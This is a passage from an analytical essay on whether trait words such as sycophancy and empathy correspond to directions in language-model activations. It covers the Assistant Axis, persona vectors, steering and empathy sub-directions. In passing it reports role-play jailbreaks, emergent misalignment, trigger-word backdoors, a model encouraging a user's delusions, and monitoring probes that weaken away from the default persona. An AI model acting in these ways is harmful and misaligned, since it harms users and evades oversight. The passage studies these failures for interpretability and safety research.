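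Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, argued that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, not just closely connected to them. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but "you cannot correlate something with itself". Smart also distinguished lightning, which is an electrical discharge, from the way it looks to an observer, which is an effect of the discharge. Applied to models, sycophancy would be the internal state, and flattering replies would be an effect of it. A correlation between projections onto the trait direction and judges' ratings of the replies would then relate two kinds of evidence about one state.

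Place also argued that two sets of observations are of the same event when the theory behind one directly explains the other. People accept that lightning is an electrical discharge because the theory of electricity explains why an observer sees a flash. Correlation is not enough, because the tides follow the phases of the moon, yet a record of tide levels is not a record of the moon's phases.

The analogous discovery for a model would be an internal state that, together with an account of how later layers use it, explains why readers find the model's replies sycophantic. It should explain both why the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects and why it sometimes doesn't. A direction that tracks how upset the user seems might correlate well with flattery without explaining it.

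The analogy with Place's theory is limited because he applied it to experiences such as pains and after-images. He thought Ryle's analysis in terms of dispositions was "fundamentally sound" for wanting and believing, and traits seem more like these than like experiences. Extending the theory to traits therefore means identifying a disposition with the state underlying it, which dispositionalists reject.

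### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play a helpful character, often called the Assistant. Lu and colleagues searched Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for an internal state that corresponds to this character.

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, such as analyst, bard and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model separated replies in which the tested model fully adopted the role from those in which it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each role, they averaged the activations in each group that had at least ten replies. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

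They then used principal component analysis, which subtracts the average from a set of points and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the earlier example, where activations had a variance of 7 along one axis and 1 along the other, the first component would be the first axis and would account for 7/8 of the variance, or 87.5%.

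Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was very similar in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default replies lay almost at the evaluator end.

The researchers defined the Assistant Axis separately, as the average activation for default replies minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. At the middle layer, the angle between this axis and the first component was less than 45° in every model. That is a small angle in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

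Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using prompts that encouraged or discouraged each one. They kept a trait if the judge's scores for the encouraged and discouraged replies differed by at least 50 points out of 100 in at least ten pairs. This filter was lenient because each trait had more than a thousand pairs. It seems to have excluded at most one trait in any model.

Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the trait directions in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The first component ran roughly from traits like calm and conscientious to traits like flippant and impulsive. This makes it harder to hold that each trait name refers to its own internal state. Either many of the names refer to nearly the same state, or the differences between the states lie in the smaller components.

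### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers asked models questions such as "Who are you?" while prompting them to play roles near the Assistant end. When Qwen was playing an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. The far end of the axis doesn't correspond to any one character, since Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

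They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without a jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies.

A gentler intervention, called activation capping, changes an activation only if its projection falls below a chosen threshold $\tau$:

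$$h \leftarrow h - \hat v\,\min(h\cdot\hat v - \tau,\; 0)$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the unit direction was (0.6, 0.8). With a threshold of 2.0, the activation (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero, becomes (2, 1). An activation already at (2, 1) stays there.

Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the true reduction is probably somewhat smaller.

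### What a position on the axis predicts

If the axis captures a real state, a model's position on it should predict later behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave each model a role and an innocuous question, recorded its position on the axis during the reply, and then made a harmful request. They tested 2,750 combinations of role and question, following each with 440 different harmful requests.

Models further from the Assistant end tended to give more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, but those far from it varied in how harmful they were. For example, the angel and demon roles lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

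The evidence about odd replies in longer conversations is less systematic. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. Drift sometimes accompanied disturbing replies. For example, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're touching the edges of something real". These cases were selected, so they don't show how often drift leads to such replies.

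The text of the conversation also contains much of this information. The researchers used a small embedding model to turn each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. These embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the language model's position on the axis during its next reply. In the harm test, anyone who read the system prompt could tell a demon from an angel, but position on the axis could not distinguish them.

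Another result suggests that the first principal component partly reflects how a network represents the text it reads. The researchers fed the trained Gemma's replies to the base model, which was never trained as an Assistant. The first principal component was almost the same as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.93.

Researchers could test whether the axis adds anything by predicting harmful replies from the text alone, then checking whether including the model's position on the axis improves the prediction. Lu and colleagues' main analysis of harm doesn't make this comparison, so the correlations may reflect only what a careful reader could have predicted from the text. A projection could still add information about how a particular model responds to a text, since two models can respond differently to the same words.

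The interventions are better evidence for an internal state. When the researchers applied capping and replayed the conversation about the user's worried family, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. The user's messages were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference. This shows that the internal state can affect replies, but not that measuring the state predicts replies better than the text does.

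### Personas and the vectors that gate them

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use such findings to ask which parts of a language model's activity would belong to the same mind, if it has one. They describe a persona as a stable, coherent set of dispositions that persona vectors "gate".

Beckmann and Butlin draw part of their evidence from emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they then asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't plausibly have created the pathways that produce malicious answers about dinner guests, so those pathways must already have existed. In their view, the training made them accessible by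 shifting the model's activations along a persona vector.

Gating is a weaker relation than identity. A position along a persona vector selects among pathways, but the rest of the network determines where those pathways lead, so the same position could produce different behaviour if the later layers were different. An identity theorist would therefore do better to identify a persona with the vector and the pathways together. Beckmann and Butlin's account doesn't require this identity claim, and a dispositionalist could accept most of it.

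One of Beckmann and Butlin's own experiments raises a further problem for identifying a persona with a position on the Assistant Axis. In a conversation where Qwen gradually comes to present itself as conscious, they capped the activations only during Qwen's replies. Its position stayed near the Assistant during those replies but hardly changed while it processed the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. If so, a position on the axis can describe either the model or the user, depending on whose turn it is.

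The persona must then persist through the user's turns in some other way. A model stores some of its earlier computations so that later tokens can draw on them. Beckmann and Butlin edited this stored information at the positions of Qwen's own earlier words, moving it towards the Assistant. In all ten attempts, Qwen answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" before the edit and a language model after it. They describe both experiments as preliminary, but the second suggests that a persona persists partly through stored computations from what the model has already written.

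Beckmann and Butlin consider three answers to what happens to a mind when the persona changes during a conversation:

- On the *virtual instance view*, each conversation with a given model has one mind, whose character changes. They compare it to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain.
- On the *instance-persona view*, the first mind gives way to a second one.
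- On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that generates a persona. A user who lost a chatbot character and recovered it in a new conversation would be talking to the same mind again.

Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these answers, but the choice affects what a trait score describes. If a model becomes sycophantic halfway through a conversation, its average projection could describe one mind that changed or combine readings from two minds. The model-persona view also requires personas to occupy separate regions with natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence for such regions, and finding a few main dimensions doesn't show that there are boundaries along them.

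### Traits that are present but unexpressed

The main advantage of identifying a trait with an internal state is that it allows the trait to be present without showing in behaviour. Dispositionalists can accept some of these cases, such as a brittle glass that nobody has hit. But an internal state could also be active in a situation that would normally reveal it and still have no visible effect, because something else blocks it. For example, two models could give equally blunt feedback although only one is suppressing a tendency to flatter. Their behaviour would differ if the suppression failed under a new kind of prompt.

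This view could also explain why a model's self-reports differ from its conduct, since training might block a trait in one kind of output but not in another. Confirming this would require finding both the internal state and the mechanism that blocks its expression.

Lu and colleagues' test of harmful requests comes close to detecting an unexpressed tendency. The model first answered an unrelated question, and the position of its activations during that answer partly predicted how it would respond to the harmful request. But the model was already playing its role, so the character may have been just as visible in the text of the answer.

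A projection can miss an unexpressed trait, just as a behavioural test can. Beckmann and Butlin mention models trained to turn malicious when they encounter a trigger word. Until the word appears, the activations may look normal along the relevant direction, because the tendency lies in the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned during training.

A defender can reply that the weights are internal too. But if having the right pathways in the weights is enough, Beckmann and Butlin's account of emergent misalignment would imply that ordinary models are already evil, since they contain the pathways for evil replies. The defender needs to distinguish merely containing these pathways from readily using them. The obvious test is what the model would do in various circumstances, which makes the trait depend on dispositions again.

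### When behaviour can refute a label

The freedom to posit hidden traits is also the view's main risk. If projections onto a sycophancy direction are high during blunt replies, a defender can say that the model is suppressing its sycophancy. If they are low during flattering replies, the defender can say that the model flattered the user for some other reason. Either explanation might be true, but a researcher who always accepts such explanations will never discover that the direction is mislabelled.

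The angel and the demon show how this could happen. If Lu and colleagues had called the far end of their axis "malice", the angel's better conduct might have looked like suppressed malice. A simpler explanation is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant, and that characters at the same distance can behave very differently.

Place and Smart both treat the identity of mental states with brain states as an empirical hypothesis, and Smart accepts that scientists might one day abandon even the electrical account of lightning. Their arguments therefore don't support giving an activation direction a trait label that behaviour can't refute.

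Researchers can reduce the risk by specifying in advance what blocks a trait and what would release it. Suppose they think that training models to give neutral feedback has hidden their sycophancy. Weakening the effects of that training should then produce more flattery in models with high projections onto the sycophancy direction than in models with low ones. If the flattery never appears, the researchers should stop calling the models sycophantic. Removal experiments, discussed below, can help test such predictions. Zeng and colleagues' survey of 53 traits is relevant to how often models represent a trait they don't show.

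## The view that one trait name covers several things

Pluralism, the fourth view, holds that trait words and directions don't correspond one to one. The three views described so far differ on whether sycophancy is an attribute behind both measurements, a pattern of conduct, or an internal state, but all of them treat "sycophancy" as the name of one thing. Under pluralism, one word may cover several internal states, two words may refer largely to the same state, and the state behind a word may change with the character a model is playing. Jingle and jangle fallacies would then be as common with directions as with questionnaires. Whether behaviour and direction are one construct would have to be answered separately for narrower tendencies under particular conditions, rather than once for each trait.

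Pluralists need to show that raising one part of a trait leaves the others unchanged or lowers them. Showing that a trait has parts is not enough. Each of the Big Five has many, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) points out that a direction for a Big Five trait is an average over quite different questionnaire items. An average is still a good measure if its parts rise and fall together.

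### Three parts of empathy

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, looked for separate parts of empathy in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used EPITOME, an existing scheme for analysing replies to people who seek support online. In this scheme, emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations show an understanding of the person's situation, and explorations ask about it. Classifiers trained on human annotations score each of the three from 0 to 2.

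For each part, the researchers ran 100 Reddit replies that contained it and 100 that didn't through the models, and took the difference between the two mean activations as the direction. People wrote and labelled these replies, so the directions depend less on a language model's stereotypes than most trait directions do. The researchers then used the directions to steer the models at layer 15 as the models answered 200 posts.

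Each direction raised its intended part in all three models, but none raised empathy as a whole. In Llama, steering towards explorations raised the exploration score by 0.57 and lowered emotional reactions by 0.225. In Qwen, steering towards emotional reactions raised them by 0.100 and explorations by slightly more, 0.115. Even prompting Llama to be an empathetic person raised only emotional reactions, by 0.175, and lowered interpretations by 0.25 and explorations by 0.11. In the other two models, the same prompt raised both emotional reactions and interpretations.

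Ha and colleagues suggest that some of this trade-off may arise because questions take up space in a reply that would otherwise go to acknowledging feelings. The direction for explorations may also capture something quite shallow, such as a final question mark, because the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each reply, and replies that explore someone's situation often end with a question. They regard steering along this direction as control over what the classifier detects, not as evidence of deeper curiosity.

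The scores are uncertain too. When GPT-5-mini rated the same replies using EPITOME's own instructions, it gave Llama's unsteered replies an average of 1.875 out of 2 for interpretations, while the classifier gave them 0.46. Steering raised the classifier's score by 0.32 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.03. GPT-5-mini's score had little room to rise, but the two graders evidently use different criteria for an interpretation, so even this narrower name may cover more than one thing.

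### What the angles between the parts show

Ha and colleagues also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then removed from each direction everything it shared with the other two and compared the remainders.

| Pair | Cosine, original directions | Cosine, remainders |
|---|---|---|
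| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.32 to −0.25 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.53 to −0.45 | 0.45 to 0.53 |

The change of sign follows from the arithmetic. Take the directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is −0.6. Removing the first direction's component along the second leaves (0.64, 0.48), and removing the second's component along the first leaves (0, 0.8). The cosine between these remainders is +0.6. With three directions the calculation is longer, but the original cosines still determine the new ones. Llama's original values of 0.08, −0.29 and −0.45 give 0.06, 0.29 and 0.45, which match the published values. The last column therefore adds no information about how the models represent empathy.

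Steering with the remainders is more informative. In Llama, the remainder for interpretations had half the effect of the original direction (0.16 instead of 0.32), even after the researchers rescaled it to the same length. The remainder for explorations had 84% of the original direction's effect, and that drop is within the variation between repeated runs. The direction for interpretations therefore seems to get part of its effect from what it shares with the others.

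The choice of replies used to compute the directions explains much of the overlap. If replies that interpret rarely ask questions, a direction for interpretations will include the absence of questions. When Ha and colleagues recomputed Llama's directions from replies matched on the other two parts, the cosine between emotional reactions and interpretations weakened from −0.395 to −0.124, and the one between explorations and interpretations from −0.406 to −0.137. Each direction still steered its own part about as well as before.

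Ha and colleagues conclude that the three parts are not independent. For the pluralist, it matters more that no pair of directions has a strong positive cosine. If a single empathy direction lay behind all three parts, their directions should point in much the same way. Matching holds the other parts constant, which could have hidden a common direction, but the directions computed without matching didn't point the same way either. This is good evidence that "empathy", as EPITOME defines it, doesn't name one direction in these models. A direction computed from a general description of empathy would mix the parts in proportions that depend on the examples.

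### Sycophancy as a composite

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy also has several sources. They suggest five combinations of narrow traits from the HEXACO personality model, each of which could make a model agree too readily. Three of them are:

- Flexibility and sentimentality with little inquisitiveness would lead a model to go along with users' feelings, especially when a statement is emotionally charged.
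- Social self-esteem and patience with little modesty would produce tactful flattery aimed at winning favour.
- Forgivingness and fearfulness with little creativity would produce agreement that avoids conflict.

If this is right, two models could flatter users equally often for different reasons, and suppressing one source might do nothing about another.

The evidence so far consists of cosine similarities between trait directions in four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Jain and colleagues computed one direction for sycophancy and one for each of the six broad HEXACO traits, each from 200 contrasting pairs of texts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the extraversion direction and had little or no similarity to the directions for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality.

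These results don't fit the proposal very well. Three of the five combinations include a component of emotionality, such as fearfulness, though a narrow component could matter even if the broad trait does not. Sycophancy was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, and Jain and colleagues attribute this similarity to modesty. But HEXACO says that people low in honesty-humility flatter others to get what they want, and the combination for tactful flattery subtracts modesty. The similarities may arise because the texts for sycophancy, extraversion and honesty-humility share a pleasant tone.

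A cosine also can't show that one trait is made up of others, because traits can have similar directions without one being part of another. Jain and colleagues therefore plan to add and subtract the proposed combinations of directions during generation. The most useful result would be a double dissociation, in which one direction changes how often a model gives up correct answers but not how often it validates users' feelings, and another does the reverse. Training had opposite effects on OLMo 3's sycophancy scores, which makes this result plausible, but one internal state could also produce those effects if training changed how it influences behaviour on different tasks.

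The examples used to compute a sycophancy direction favour some kinds of sycophancy over others. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed such a direction for OLMo 3 7B and had a judge model label the sycophantic replies with three categories taken from ELEPHANT. Emotional validation was rare compared with indirectness and acceptance of the user's premises. The researchers note that their prompts partly determined this mix. A low projection onto this direction would therefore be weak evidence that a reply doesn't validate the user's feelings.

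### Different names, overlapping directions

Pluralists also point to directions that have different names but largely coincide. In *PERSONA*, several pairs of directions from different Big Five traits overlap strongly, although the paper describes its ten directions, one for each end of each trait, as nearly perpendicular. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found similar overlaps among Big Five directions computed from texts labelled high or low on each trait.

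| Pair | Cosine | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | *PERSONA* |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | *PERSONA* |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | *PERSONA* |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | *PERSONA* |
| Openness and extraversion | 0.682 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.554 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.036 | Bhandari and colleagues |

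Bhandari and colleagues also report that three principal components account for 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions in each of four models. Because the analysis subtracts the average first, five directions can have at most four components, and three of these would account for 75% of the variance even if the directions were perpendicular and of equal length. The individual cosines are therefore better evidence of overlap.

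In *PERSONA*, overlap had a measurable but limited effect on behaviour. Steering a model strongly towards nervousness raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, a side effect about 18% as large as the intended one. Side effects were also additive. Steering towards nervousness and inventiveness together brought carelessness to 11.2, exactly the score predicted by adding the separate effects.

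The researchers also varied steering towards compassion while holding steering towards outgoingness constant. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They treat this as proof of causal independence, but it covers only one pair of traits. Outgoing and careless would have been a harder test than this pair, which they don't single out for overlap.

The effect on carelessness is smaller than expected from the geometry. If the two vectors have similar lengths, adding the nervous vector twice moves the activations 2 × 0.601 = 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector once. Adding the careless vector once raised the carelessness score to 83.8. So most of what the two directions share doesn't seem to be carelessness, at least not of a kind the judge recognised.

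A possible explanation is that both directions lead away from the model's default character. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but very low for nervous and careless. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the main component of their trait directions had calm and conscientious at one end. Calm and dependable might then overlap because both describe the Assistant, without having much else in common.

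### When overlap is an error

Overlap is an error if it comes from the examples and not from the traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), for example, the researchers plotted their examples along a warmth direction and a sycophancy direction. Hardly any fell in the region for warm but not sycophantic text, even after they made the two directions perpendicular. The researchers believe that some items show both traits, although each was supposed to show only one. By contrast, examples of coordination and power separated clearly.

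A calculation can't separate two traits if the examples don't distinguish them. To separate warmth from sycophancy, a researcher needs replies that are warm but not sycophantic, such as a kind explanation of why a business plan will fail. Ha and colleagues used a version of this remedy, matched replies, which removed about two thirds of the overlap with interpretations.

Overlap between trait vectors can also reflect a real relation between the traits. Openness and extraversion tend to go together in people, so a model that learned about people should represent them as related. *PERSONA* explains its own results similarly, noting that text often describes anxious people as distracted and outgoing people as impulsive. It calls such links stereotypes, but not flaws in the vectors. A model can learn a stereotype that is false of people, and its own behaviour may not conform to that stereotype.

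Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by making all five directions perpendicular, but this made steering much weaker, so they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They think some traits rely on shared meaning that a model needs to respond coherently, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their natural range.

Weaker steering is ambiguous evidence for this explanation, because removing a component unrelated to the trait can also weaken a direction's effect. In the gambling study by Kocielnik and colleagues, some of the directions that changed questionnaire answers came from descriptions of risk-taking and others from Big Five profiles. When the researchers removed from the risk directions what they shared with the other self-report directions, only 7% of the effect remained, compared with 33% for the Big Five directions. Blocking twelve "shortcut" directions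 in the models' activations also largely abolished steering, while blocking twelve random ones made almost no difference. The risk directions therefore seem to have worked mostly through general ways of answering questionnaires.

Trait vectors don't have to overlap either. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) computes the Big Five vectors one after another, accounting for the shift caused by the earlier ones. The resulting vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers can adjust several traits independently. This weakens the case that a model can't express one trait without another. But the method is designed to produce separate controls, so it doesn't show that the traits vary separately when nobody is steering the model.

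Researchers can compare the overlap with unsteered behaviour to tell whether it is an error or a real relation. If raters who judge each trait separately find that nervous replies also tend to be careless, the overlap probably reflects a real relation. If not, it more likely comes from the examples or from a general component such as distance from the Assistant. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) suggests a further check for combinations of traits. It extracts a direction for the combination itself and then measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain.

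### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually compute a trait direction while the model is acting as its default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) examines whether the direction stays the same when the model is prompted to adopt a different persona. The researchers recomputed the directions under various personas.

The direction for a trait such as assertiveness varied substantially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Where the directions differed more, steering affected behaviour differently and probes varied in how well they worked. The researchers warn that tools built for the Assistant may become less reliable as a model moves away from that character, which is when monitoring matters most.

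Pluralists can take this to mean that "assertiveness" refers to different internal states in different characters. But assertive behaviour also differs in content between characters. A drill sergeant's assertive reply might be an order, and a diplomat's might be a polite refusal to give way. A direction computed as a difference of means will include these differences even if the same internal state contributes to both replies. Steering each persona with the part that all the directions share would help to distinguish these explanations. If the shared part works as well as a persona's own direction, the rest of that direction may only reflect style.

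Ha and colleagues found a related mismatch in their empathy study. They gave the three models personas such as "cynical person", "engineer" and "psychotherapist", and compared the replies with those of a plain "person". The cynical persona lowered the emotional-reactions score by 0.39 to 0.74, and the projection onto the emotional-reactions direction fell too. For occupations and demographic groups, however, the scores often changed while the projections hardly changed.

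Together, the three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the squared size of the average shift in activations that a persona caused. Three random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would account for about 0.07%, so the empathy directions capture more of the shift than chance would predict. A persona changes much besides empathy, so the low percentage alone isn't surprising. The changes in score without a matching change in projection are harder to explain if empathy is one trait. They suggest that a model can become less empathetic through changes that the empathy directions miss.

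### Agreement with human impressions

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* is the strongest evidence that the relations between trait directions don't look haphazard. They should look haphazard if trait names attached to directions haphazardly. The paper's human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as closely related if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

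The researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B to play characters known for a trait, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and gave it situations that would bring out the trait. For each scale, they subtracted the mean activations for one end from those for the other. This gave directions for 385 scales and a similarity for each of the 73,920 pairs of scales. These similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.765. The correlation was still 0.708 after the researchers excluded pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

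The choice of characters raised the agreement somewhat. The researchers picked those with the most extreme human ratings, but these characters have other traits too. Baelish is ambitious as well as cunning, so a direction computed partly from Baelish may link the two traits just as the human ratings do. On 220 scales for which both versions worked, leaving out the characters' names lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance.

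The directions also worked on a different kind of text, quotations from 256 characters who had played no part in computing the directions. When the researchers projected these quotations onto the directions, the resulting profile for a typical character correlated with the human ratings at 0.33. In one failure, Aladdin's clever talk made him appear studious and disciplined, while people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. The researchers conclude that the projections capture a "speech persona", the character that someone's words present, which can differ from the person's deeper disposition.

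These results rule out the extreme form of this view, in which trait labels are arbitrary, but they don't show that each name refers to one thing. The warmth and competence axes alone account for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions, so many of the names must overlap heavily. A trait's direction can also keep the same position relative to the others even if its name covers several tendencies. The direction for "empathetic" would probably lie near "kind" and far from "cruel" whether it was computed from replies that express concern or from replies that ask questions.

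The model and people are therefore best described as sharing a vocabulary, because both relate trait words to one another in similar ways. This is useful for interpreting a direction. But the human ratings record impressions of fictional characters, and the researchers did not test whether this geometry affects the model's behaviour. A construct in Cronbach and Meehl's sense would also need to predict that behaviour.

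### Persona vectors in pretraining

Continuity over training is another argument for treating a trait as one construct. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They tried to extract directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each version. These early models can't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

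Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet many early directions still steered the finished chat model. A cosine of 0.3 is substantial, since random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, but it means that only about 9% of the squared length is shared. Either this shared part produces most of the steering effect, or quite different directions can produce the same judged trait.

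The content of the texts used to compute the directions also changed during training. Cruelty for pleasure became more common in the evil texts early in training, and indirectness became steadily rarer in the sycophantic ones. When the researchers repeated the study on another model, Apertus 8B, they again found the growth in cruelty but not the decline in indirectness. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover a different mixture of qualities at different stages of one model's training, and in different models.

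Some results do suggest that the traits are distinct and lasting. Steering towards evil reached full strength early in pretraining, while steering towards humour barely worked even by the end. After pretraining, learning from demonstrations weakened steering only for impoliteness, while learning from preferences between replies weakened it for evil and sycophancy. Evil and impoliteness had changed in parallel through most of pretraining, so their different responses to later training are evidence that the two names refer to different things.

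Moskvoretskii and colleagues also computed a separate evil direction from each of three kinds of text (descriptions of what Alex would do, dialogues and stories) and tested each direction on all three. The direction from stories raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the direction from dialogues did (18.8). Of the nine combinations, only the dialogue direction applied to stories had no statistically significant effect. These results support a single construct better than the match with human impressions does, because the directions changed what the model wrote in formats not used to compute them. But all three formats involve writing about an evil character, and the risk-taking directions failed only when the researchers moved from descriptions to choices in a game.

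## Whether behaviour can single out one direction

Researchers often use steering to justify naming a direction after a trait. If steering with a vector makes the replies more sycophantic, they conclude that they have found the sycophancy direction. But if many other vectors would have changed the replies in the same way, this result can't show which of them is the trait. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies the trait with an internal state, because they have to say which state it is. Two vectors that steer a model identically can also give the same reply different scores for the trait, which makes the choice of vector matter for measurement.

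In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that the problem is general. They prove that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector. They also report experiments that seem to confirm this, but the experiments are much less convincing than the proof.

### Why different vectors can steer identically

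Let $h$ be the activation at some layer, a list of $d$ numbers. The later layers turn it into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. If the change is small, the logits $o$ change roughly in proportion to it:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of the activation. Each number in it is the rate at which one logit changes as one activation entry changes. Multiplying $J$ by $v$ therefore gives the rate at which each logit changes when the activation is steered along $v$.

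Now suppose that moving along some other vector $v_0$ leaves every logit unchanged, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

To this approximation, steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. The same holds for any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$. If $J$ responds to $r$ independent directions, its null space has $d - r$ dimensions.

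Suppose an activation has two entries and the output is their sum, $h_1 + h_2$, so that $J = (1, 1)$. Adding either $v = (1, 1)$ or $v' = (2, 0)$ to the activation raises the output by 2.

| | $v = (1, 1)$ | $v' = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output from adding the vector | 2 | 2 |
| Projection of the activation (0, 3) | 2.12 | 0 |
| Projection of the activation (3, 0) | 2.12 | 3 |
| Output for (0, 3) after removing the direction | 0 | 3 |

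The vectors differ by (1, −1), which has no effect on the output, so a researcher who only steers can't distinguish them. But projecting activations onto them can give different results. The activations (0, 3) and (3, 0) produce the same output, and projection onto $v$ scores them equally, but projection onto $v'$ gives 0 and 3.

Behaviour can still distinguish the two vectors, because removing them has different effects. The direction (1, 1) also stands out because projection onto it is always proportional to the output. The perpendicular vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) steer equally well only because they contain the same amount of (1, 1). Finding perpendicular vectors with equal effects is therefore not enough to rule out that the network responds to a single direction.

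### What the proof assumes

The example had to have a null space because it maps two numbers to one. A language model maps a few thousand numbers to tens of thousands of logits, so $J$ could in principle respond to every direction, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

$J$ also changes with the prompt. Suppose the output after a second prompt is $h_1 - h_2$. Adding (1, 1) then leaves the output unchanged, while adding (2, 0) still raises it by 2, so behaviour on the two prompts together distinguishes the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that extra prompts won't distinguish the vectors in practice because the model's weights determine the null space. They illustrate this with prompts that all use the same dimensions, but they don't measure whether real prompts use the same dimensions.

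Finally, the proof covers small changes and the logits for a single token. Stronger steering can break the approximation, and a vector that doesn't change the next token's logits might still affect later tokens, because attention carries information forward.

### Random additions and alternative vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean-difference vector from 50 pairs of prompts. One formality pair contrasted a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter. They then steered the models and used classifiers to score the replies.

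They first added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and checked whether the scores changed on 100 new prompts. They measured the change with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, *d* averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. If the scores were independent, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so the additions made almost no detectable difference.

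They also compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and *d* was 0.19.

With 50 random additions per trait, however, the average *d* exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a comparison of different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these high values to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores should make *d* smaller, because the formula for *d* divides by their variation.

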